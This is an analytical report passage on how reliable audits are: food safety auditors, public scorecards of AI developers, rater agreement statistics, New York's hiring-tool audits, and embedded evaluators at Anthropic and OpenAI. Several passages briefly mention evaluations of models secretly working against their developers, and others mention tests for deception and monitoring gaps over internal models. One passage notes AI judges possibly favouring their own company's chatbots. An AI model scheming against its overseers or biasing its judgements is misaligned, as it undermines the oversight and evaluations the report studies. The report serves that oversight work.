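Auditors dispute the charge that clients can buy good scores. AIB's president said that its inspections were tough no matter who paid, and that its auditors had no personal stake because they earned salaries rather than commissions. But AIB itself still needed clients, because audits brought in nearly half of its income.

An auditor also has a reputation to protect. After the peanut outbreak, the retailer Costco told its suppliers to stop using AIB. In Gujarat, the researchers found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even under the old system. But an auditor can win clients with a reputation for leniency, and outbreaks are too rare to expose most bad audits. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Challenges to Third-Party Food Safety Audits and Certification* (2013) argues that competition for clients produces a race to the bottom.

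A market with fewer auditors might reward accuracy more, because each has more to lose from a scandal. Credit rating agencies are a discouraging example. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. AI evaluators could face similar pressure, since there are few large developers and losing one as a client could seriously hurt an evaluator's business.

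Lawsuits could make careless audits more expensive for auditors. Food Safety News reported in 2011 that auditors had so far avoided lawsuits from victims of foodborne illness. After the listeria deaths, the retailer Kroger brought a claim accusing Primus of misrepresenting conditions at the farm. According to barfblog's *Hairnets and pole barns*, Primus replied that nobody had hired it to test for microbes, and that people would have bought and eaten the melons whatever score it gave. The second argument is awkward for an auditor because it implies that the score made no difference.

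Lytton's *Exposing Private Third-Party Food Safety Auditors to Civil Liability for Negligence* examines negligence claims as a remedy. The threat of a claim gives auditors a reason to be careful even when their clients would prefer otherwise. But no experiment comparable to the one in Gujarat has tested liability, and a court can't easily hold an auditor responsible for a hazard that the agreed checklist left out.

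The food industry has responded with accreditation, in which an outside body approves auditors and their standards. Supermarket News describes an international scheme, the Global Food Safety Initiative, and an affiliated institute that certifies audit firms. Primus Labs didn't offer that institute's audits, so the Jensen Farms case isn't evidence that those audits fail. The results from Gujarat are more worrying, because every auditor there was certified and could lose the certificate for cheating. Accreditation probably can't keep auditors honest unless someone also checks their findings.

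Buyers can do some of that checking. According to Doering, a food lawyer, *Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2012) advises companies to test for microbes as well as commission audits, and to have staff who can judge how much weight to give an audit result. In 2009, Costco and Kraft already supplemented private audits with their own inspections and tests, and many large retailers began testing cantaloupes for listeria after the Jensen Farms outbreak. Large customers of AI developers could also run their own tests, if they have the expertise and the developer gives them enough access.

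## Public scorecards of AI developers and how far raters agree

Developers don't choose who rates them on a public scorecard, so the raters have less reason to please them than a hired auditor has. But the raters work mostly from published documents and have to turn long, often vague policies into numbers. The non-profit SaferAI has published its reasons for every score, so its scorecard is a good one to examine.

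### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues adapted their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the developer defines the most risk it will accept in each area. For biological weapons, it could express this limit as a number of deaths. The researchers score each criterion at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the developer "may consider" doing something.

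The criterion on publishing risk assessments shows how the levels work. OpenAI scored 75% for committing to release the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for each major deployment decision. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 50% for listing the risks it covers and promising documentation for its models. Google DeepMind scored 25% because it lists the capabilities it tracks but doesn't commit to publishing its assessments.

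The criteria fall into four parts. The researchers weighted the criteria within each part by importance and counted the four parts equally.

| Company | Governance | Risk treatment | Risk analysis | Risk identification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
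| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The median total score is 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because the criteria describe an ideal taken from much older industries. Still, nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, and none reached 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could check.

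Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they rate only written commitments, so a developer with good internal practices but a vague framework will score too low, and one that breaks its promises will score too high. For example, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report such results. The researchers also acknowledge that they don't judge whether a promised process is any good, so a developer can score well for setting a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

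Six other companies have no score because they hadn't published the frameworks they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A developer can therefore avoid a bad score by publishing no framework. Scores also go out of date. Anthropic replaced the framework behind its 34% in February 2026, and the new version no longer commits the company to pausing on its own.

### Why nobody can calculate the raters' agreement

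One SaferAI researcher scored risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another scored governance. Two more then checked that every score was consistent between companies and soundly reasoned, and the team revised until few disagreements remained.

This process probably improved the scores, but it produced no data on their reliability because no two people scored the same criteria independently. A reviewer who sees a colleague's score and explanation first will probably disagree with that score less than one who starts with a blank form.

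Dividing the scoring this way also makes the four parts harder to compare. A company that had copied the best commitment on every criterion would have scored 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can borrow governance practices from other industries, while good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. That is plausible, but the person who scored governance may also have been a more generous marker.

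AI evaluation papers often omit agreement figures. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers related to evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the share for the whole field could be lower.

SaferAI has at least made a reliability study easy to run by publishing the relevant quotations and its reasoning for all 780 scores, more than 100,000 words in total. A second team could score the same frameworks independently, compare its results with SaferAI's, and see which passages caused any disagreements.

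### How much depends on a few judgements

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about whether a framework addresses a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). If all 65 criteria had equal weight, moving three of them from 25% to 50% would add

3 × 25 / 65 = 1.2 percentage points

to a company's total. Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind, or about 0.75 points if one averages the scores for the four parts. Three such changes would therefore put Google DeepMind ahead. They would also reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI.

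Rater disagreement is less likely to reverse the order of companies whose totals are further apart. Suppose a second rater scored 13 of the 65 criteria 25 points higher or lower than the first, in random directions. The differences would mostly cancel, and a company's total would typically change by about 1.4 points. The totals have a standard deviation of about 8 points, so the ICC would be close to 0.99. SaferAI's ranking could therefore be highly reliable by the usual measure even if the order of Meta and Google DeepMind remained a toss-up.

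Errors don't always cancel out, though. The raters knew whose framework they were reading, and a rater who thinks well of a company might read its ambiguous passages generously throughout. Raising 16 of Google DeepMind's scores by 25 points each would add about 6 points to its overall score and move it from fifth place to third.

The ranking also depends on the weights. If governance counted half as much as each of the other parts, OpenAI would lead with 33.0% to Anthropic's 32.1%. If governance didn't count at all, G42 would drop from third place to fifth.

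SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose in a footnote. This resembles the cantaloupe case, in which an audit firm may have had to assess a change that its own president had recommended. G42's score may still be right, and readers can check the reasoning behind it. But even fair scoring would favour a company whose advisers share the raters' view of what a framework should contain, so the score is weak evidence that G42 takes more care than the companies below it.

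### A panel of experts instead of a checklist

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers much more than written frameworks. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The evidence came from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

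Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, so two experts who agree on every fact can give different grades if one cares most about outside testing and the other about plans for controlling future systems. Some indicators are only loosely connected to safety. For example, a company gets credit for answering the institute's survey and endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

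Because seven experts grade the same companies on the same evidence, their grades could be used to measure how far raters agree. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a company got a C because all seven experts gave it about a C or because some gave it a B and others a D. The institute could release the grades without the experts' names.

Letter grades add some further noise. OpenAI's average fell from 2.31 in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to 2.28 in the two-page summary of its July *AI Safety Index* (2026). That 0.03-point drop took it below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute marked the resulting C as a decline.

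Seven of the eight companies that appear in both editions scored lower in July. They may have become less careful, but the institute had also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and two of the eight earlier experts had left and one new expert had joined. The order of the eight companies changed moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relationship). xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

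Another public scorecard, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, rates how well companies work to prevent catastrophic risks. It was last updated in September 2025. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how open developers are about their models. A developer that candidly described weak safeguards could score well, so the index is a poor guide to safety by itself.

Some scorecards also draw on others. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its grades on safety frameworks, and it uses AI Lab Watch's list of research for part of its grades on existential safety. If SaferAI overlooked a passage in a framework, the institute's experts might miss it too. Agreement between the institute and SaferAI is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent raters would be.

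### Do the scorecards rank companies in the same order?

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rated five companies. The December 2025 index is the closest in date to SaferAI's scores.

| Company | SaferAI total | Index score, December 2025 | Index grade for safety framework, December 2025 | Index score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.67 | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.31 | C+ | 2.28 |
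| Meta | 21% | 1.10 | D+ | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.08 | C+ | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | 1.17 | D+ | 0.65 |

Both scorecards rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they order the other three companies differently. The rank correlation between SaferAI's totals and the December scores is 0.70. With only five companies, two random orderings would match at least that well about 12% of the time. Using the July scores raises the correlation to 0.90, only because Meta and xAI changed places. So the agreement could be anywhere from modest to very good.

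Raters disagree most clearly about how Meta compares with Google DeepMind. SaferAI rates Meta slightly higher, but Google DeepMind scores nearly a full grade higher in the December index. According to Stelling and colleagues, AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

They reply that the scorecards measure different things and so complement each other. SaferAI looks only at the commitments in each company's framework. Meta's framework describes specific threats in more detail than Google DeepMind's, which often uses vaguer wording. The other scorecards also consider model cards and safety research.

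This could reasonably explain part of the gap, but the index's separate grades for safety frameworks, the subject of SaferAI's study, suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. In December, the institute's experts still gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ for their frameworks. Across the five companies, the framework grades have a rank correlation of only 0.58 with SaferAI's totals, so narrowing the comparison to frameworks doesn't improve the match. The experts may have weighted the indicators differently, or their general opinion of each company may have influenced how they graded its framework. By July, the framework grades for Google DeepMind and Meta had moved closer, to a C and a C−.

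If the scorecards disagree because they measure different things, they can't all be good measures of which company is safest. A reader who wants to know that would have to decide which scorecard to believe, but none of them has been compared with a record of harm.

### How well experts agree about AI safety

The scorecards include no figures on rater agreement, so the best available clues come from studies in which experts rated something else about AI. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. Each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of possible harm and how clearly the chatbot explained its limitations. They had detailed descriptions of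 each score and 90 minutes of training, and they didn't know which AI model had written which reply.

The ICC for a single psychiatrist was 0.27 over all eight factors, so about a quarter of the variation in ratings came from real differences between replies. For individual factors, the ICC ranged from 0.30 for active listening to 0.09 for explaining the chatbot's limitations.

One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 on that last factor. In interviews, this psychiatrist said a high score required the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. A second psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the second gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2.

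Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible ideas of good care, which better measurement can't reconcile. Their conclusion may be too pessimistic about this factor, because all three psychiatrists could presumably have agreed on whether a reply stated that it came from an AI. A designer could make that the criterion, although someone would still have to decide whether such a statement is necessary. The study has only three raters, so one unusual psychiatrist can lower the figures considerably.

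The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous subjects. Their ratings differed from their average by about 0.60 points for replies that might encourage suicidal thoughts or reinforce hallucinations, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention deficit disorder. If AI auditors do the same, they will agree least where mistakes do the most harm.

Averaging several raters helps. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if the Future of Life Institute's experts agreed only as well as these psychiatrists, the average of seven would have a reliability of

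(7 × 0.27) / (1 + 6 × 0.27) = 0.72

That would be good enough to separate Anthropic from xAI, but not companies with similar scores. The real figure could be higher, because companies probably differ from each other more than these chatbot replies did. The estimate also assumes that another panel would contain a similar mix of opinions. If the institute tends to invite people who share its concerns, its panels could agree closely with each other but differ from a panel somebody else chose.

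Scoring documents may be easier than scoring conversations. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) scored research papers on AI alignment from 0 to 2 on each of eight principles, such as openness and independent checking. A second person independently scored three of the papers, and the two agreed on 83% of the scores, with a kappa of 0.79. Of these studies, this one comes closest to rating a safety framework, and its result is encouraging. But only 24 scores were compared, of which about 20 matched, so the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from 64% to 93%. Navaie's version of kappa also gives partial credit for near misses.

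### AI models as raters

An AI model can read hundreds of pages in minutes, so scorecard groups could have several models score every framework and report how well the models agree. But readers could easily misread high agreement.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had AI models play vulnerable users in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and had another AI model judge the risk. Overall risk scores from Anthropic and OpenAI judges had a correlation of 0.91. Clinicians' ratings of the same chatbot response had a correlation of only 0.41 with each other, and 0.49 with the AI judge's ratings.

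These numbers make the difference between people and AI models look larger than it is. The AI judges scored whole conversations, and the researchers combined many ratings into one score, which removes noise. The clinicians rated single exchanges on one question. The AI judge's correlation of 0.49 with the clinicians is also better than it may look, because noise in the clinicians' own ratings limits any correlation with them to about 0.64 (the square root of 0.41). The judge reached about three-quarters of that limit, so it seems to have captured much of what the clinicians' ratings had in common.

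But two AI judges can also agree because they share a bias. Developers train their models on similar text, often with similar methods, so several models might all give too much credit to a framework that sounds professional but commits the company to nothing. Caban points out that when raters all work from the same distorted evidence, their agreement shows only that they share the distortion. Comparing AI raters with each other can't reveal a shared bias, just as comparing two state inspection teams couldn't reveal serious deficiencies that both had learned to overlook.

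An AI model used as a rater might also favour models from its own company. In the main analysis by Weilnhammer and colleagues, Anthropic's models judged the conversations, and an Anthropic chatbot got the lowest average risk score, 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10. When the researchers used an OpenAI model to play the users and judge the replies instead, the same chatbot scored 1.9. They argue that this rules out favouritism because 1.9 is still better than the 3.02 of the next chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5, but that 3.02 came from the Anthropic judge. To rule out favouritism, they would also need to report how GPT-5 scored with the OpenAI judge. The same problem would arise if a scorecard group used a model from one of the companies it was rating as a judge.

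AI raters seem most useful for factual items. To check the survey of 55 papers, Caban had three AI models from different companies classify every paper independently. Caban and the models had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 on which agreement statistic a paper reported, but only 0.54 on whether the statistic suited the study. (Alpha is similar to kappa but works with any number of raters.) Each model repeated its own factual answers at least 95% of the time, so the disagreements weren't just random variation in the models' output.

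The models also had to quote the sentence that supported each answer. A program could not find 8% to 10% of these quotations in the paper. Better models may invent fewer, and a scorecard group can easily run the same check. An AI rater could probably tell whether a developer's safety framework names a risk officer, but raters are likely to disagree on questions such as whether that officer has enough power to stop a release.

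### Are developers writing frameworks to suit the criteria?

Some raters publish advice on how developers can raise their scores. SaferAI gives a suggestion for improving each of its 780 scores. The web page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists ways for each company to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". This advice is useful to a company that wants to become safer, but a less conscientious one could use it to learn what to write to get a better score.

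Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework combining the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. They treat this as evidence that companies could do much better. A company could also reach that score by copying other companies' text, since SaferAI doesn't check whether anyone carries out the commitments.

There is little sign so far that developers are doing this, since they have left many easy points unclaimed. For example, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, where a few sentences would have earned some credit.

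Two companies also revised their frameworks during SaferAI's study in ways that lost them points. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but it dropped that commitment in the August version. Google DeepMind named three internal councils responsible for oversight in one version of its framework, then replaced them with an "appropriate governance function" in the next. Stelling and colleagues focused on commitments that had become weaker, so their examples don't show whether either framework improved overall. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind's revised framework with covering more risks, including manipulation and misalignment.

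Developers may have a stronger reason to promise less than to promise more. Stelling and colleagues note that detailed commitments can expose a company to legal liability, and California can now penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. A company's lawyer might well prefer "may" to "will", even if the company then scores a few points lower on a scorecard.

Some developers may instead be changing their standards to fit their models. A draft of xAI's framework included specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft limits in tests of its hacking ability, and the final framework in August omitted those limits. The timing doesn't prove that xAI dropped the limits because of Grok 4's results, but an auditor who checked the model only against the final framework would not learn that it had exceeded them.

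Written commitments may also be easiest to make for companies with the least at stake. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that SaferAI considers to be at the frontier. Naver scored 90% on having a board committee for risk but 10% overall. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could learn from such companies, or that companies with less capable models can make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

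Meta's framework rose from D+ to C− in the Future of Life Institute's index between December and July, and the institute credits it with more detail on identifying risks and modelling threats. Meta may have improved its risk management, or only its description of it. Lu's study of nursing homes suggests checking whether Meta also improved on similar commitments that no scorecard counts. If those stayed the same or got weaker while the scored items improved, Meta was probably writing for the raters.

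## Audits of AI companies with inside access or legal force

An auditor working inside a company can sometimes check whether it does what its framework promises, which a scorecard rater can't do. A law can also require the company to commission an audit. The longest record of legally required audits comes from hiring software, where a second reviewer has repeated some of the first reviewer's checks.

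### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, describes it as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms and publication of the results. Since July 2023, employers that use such software have had to get an independent audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants.

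The audit consists mostly of calculating how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and comparing the groups. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. *Null Compliance* points out that this measures only one kind of bias, against a narrow set of groups.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one case of non-compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported at least 17 potential cases from a review of the same 32 companies, according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

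This is the closest AI equivalent to the federal re-inspections of nursing homes. Both reviewers worked from posted documents, so changes at the companies are less likely to explain the gap than changes at a nursing home would be. A company could still have replaced its summary between reviews.

The counts are of issues, not companies, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of agreement. The table shows two possibilities, assuming the Comptroller also flagged the one company the city had flagged.

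| Companies sharing the 17 issues | Companies on which the reviewers agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 16 of 32 (50%) | 0.06 |
| 6 | 27 of 32 (84%) | 0.25 |

Agreement was poor in both cases. It would have been respectable only if one or two companies accounted for all 17 issues.

The Comptroller's count may also be off, because it covers potential violations and someone auditing an agency has a reason to look for what it missed. But the Comptroller also found a likely cause of the discrepancy. The agency hadn't used its formal workbook for assessing violations or consulted the city's technology office. Those lapses are easier to fix than a real disagreement about what a rule means. DLA Piper reports that the agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

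The city had relied on complaints to find offenders. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

### Employers that post no audit

Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find by early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit, although an industry report suggests that nearly all of the 500 use some kind of hiring software.

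The other 98% were not necessarily breaking the law, because a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that decides its tool isn't covered posts nothing, so outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer that ignores the law. Researchers who study the posted audits are therefore studying a self-selected group of employers.

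The rates themselves probably don't carry over to frontier developers. A hiring audit measures one quantity, while an audit of a frontier developer ranges from computer security to how managers decide on a release. The city also had to watch a huge number of employers and could fine them at most $1,500 per violation per day. Officials in California or Brussels have a handful of large developers to watch and can fine them far more, so they can have specialists read every document.

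The task in New York was also much easier, though, because checking a short summary against a list of legal requirements takes less judgement than deciding whether a long safety framework is adequate. If one office can find a single problem where another finds 17, a regulator's approval of a developer's documents gives little assurance until somebody repeats a sample of the checks.

### Four levels of assurance

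Brundage and colleagues propose audits of frontier developers that would examine far more than documents. The table lists what each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) requires.

| Level | Duration | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus a limited amount of internal information | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
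| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems, internal safety documents, interviews across the company | Accredited auditors, cooling-off periods between jobs, income from several clients, published terms |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Payment from someone other than the developer, and an oversight body that can inspect the audit |
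| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice visits to facilities | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

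The levels differ most in how much they guard against a dishonest company. At AAL-1, auditors largely believe what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-3 should uncover most concealment. AAL-4 is designed to work even if the company takes every opportunity to cheat, which is why the researchers compare it with verifying an arms control treaty.

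A higher level also covers more of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about the system it examined and wrong about the developer. Auditors might correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled but miss that an internal version with broader permissions is not. Or they might test the public interface thoroughly and never check whether a thief could copy the model. A restaurant inspector who checks only the dining room makes the same mistake, though an AI company has more parts to inspect.

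None of the four levels requires two auditors to assess the same developer separately and report how often they agree. AAL-4 comes closest, because several teams with "no shared dependencies" must verify the findings. But they can do this without anyone recording what each team concluded beforehand. The proposal also calls for auditors to document their methods well enough for another auditor to reproduce the work, and it recommends an "auditor of auditors" that can examine the quality of audits. These measures would make it possible to study reliability, but the proposal doesn't require such a study.

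The levels describe effort and access, not measured accuracy. The researchers write that an AAL-3 conclusion is "highly likely to be true". This is a prediction, though a plausible one, since an auditor who sees more should miss less. But more evidence also means more to interpret, so two teams at AAL-3 could conceivably disagree more often than two teams at AAL-1 who both found nothing.

### What the companies agreed to

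By late 2026, two leading developers had given outside evaluators inside access. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the material to evaluators and has them publish reasoned conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

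OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors, each with its own subject: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.

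The table compares three of these arrangements. The details for OpenAI come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and further terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
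| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
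| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's assessors have less freedom. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the people Transluce sends. The pilot is similar in length to an AAL-1 audit, although Transluce will also see internal safety documents that Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-2.

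The rule about conversations with staff could matter a great deal. Nursing home inspectors interview residents at length because residents know things that aren't in any file. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo Research that a safety check was skipped, Apollo can publish this only if it finds other evidence or OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions.

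If Transluce can't settle a dispute with OpenAI's managers, it can complain to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has authority over the company and will receive the unredacted report, so it will see the evidence even if the public doesn't.

### Who pays, and in what

The evaluators' pay also varies. Transluce accepts no money for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying for this itself, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. The trial in Gujarat suggests that Anthropic is right. But Accenture is large enough that one client's fees matter less to it than they would to a small evaluator.

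An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company for access to unreleased models, which research groups value. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI can decide how much access to give. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may fear losing "continued access" after an unfavourable finding, even if their fee doesn't depend on the result.

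*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But if the report describes only the repaired system, it resembles a New York restaurant's second inspection. Assessors could avoid this by reporting both what they first found and what remained at the end.

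### Conclusions without the evidence

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with high access examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but used its right to redact to withhold most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

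METR clearly learned something from inside access that the public didn't know. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a public Anthropic report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR read a confidential version, which put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public description was accurate, but a reader could easily have inferred a much smaller speed-up, such as 1.3.

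However, readers now have to trust METR roughly as they previously had to trust Anthropic. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might have reached a different conclusion from the same files, and nobody outside can check. SaferAI's scorecard rests on thinner evidence, but anyone can score that evidence again.

Brinsa attributes the main judgement about the speed of progress to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so presumably some did not share it. A company that won't release evidence might still let evaluators publish how many of them agreed with a judgement. The count would be more informative if each evaluator wrote down an estimate before discussing it with the others.

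METR has also tried assessing several developers in one exercise. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company provided its most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to product releases, which should make it harder for a company to be at its best only around a launch. Here too, participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

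### Long access or fresh eyes?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for in-depth evaluation from inside the company. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. But a developer may use a model internally long before then, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. The article argues that tests of a final version could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who come for two weeks are unlikely to learn how such a company works, let alone notice what is missing.

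Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will, and METR isn't independent. On the last point, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges suggests that an accountant with ties that close to a client would probably have to withdraw.

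Anthropic can clearly end the arrangement, since no regulator imposed it. It is harder to judge whether METR is too close to the company. METR's 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. This doesn't mean the risk was high, but one would not expect such a conclusion from a captured auditor. Still, it is only one review, and friendship could have softened it in ways that no reader would notice.

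The Florida records suggest that inspectors find fewer violations when they keep returning to the same restaurant, though no comparable study of AI auditors seems to exist. Rotating auditors might therefore help, but it would do little about social ties if the replacements came from the same small group of experts.

Keeping the resident team and adding newcomers could uncover considerably more than rotation would. Suppose a resident team would notice 60% of a developer's serious problems and a team of newcomers 40%. Rotation would leave the developer with the newcomers' 40%. If both teams looked, and what one missed had nothing to do with what the other missed, they would find

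1 − (0.4 × 0.6) = 76%

The gain shrinks if the residents brief the newcomers first, because the newcomers will then tend to look in the same places. The newcomers should write down their concerns before the briefing, even if half of them turn out to be misunderstandings.

Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AAL-3, where a lead auditor stays for several years while many subcontractors contribute. They also suggest that people who recently left a developer could do narrow technical tasks, because few people understand the systems and a long cooling-off period might exclude too many of them.

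### Models that recognise a test

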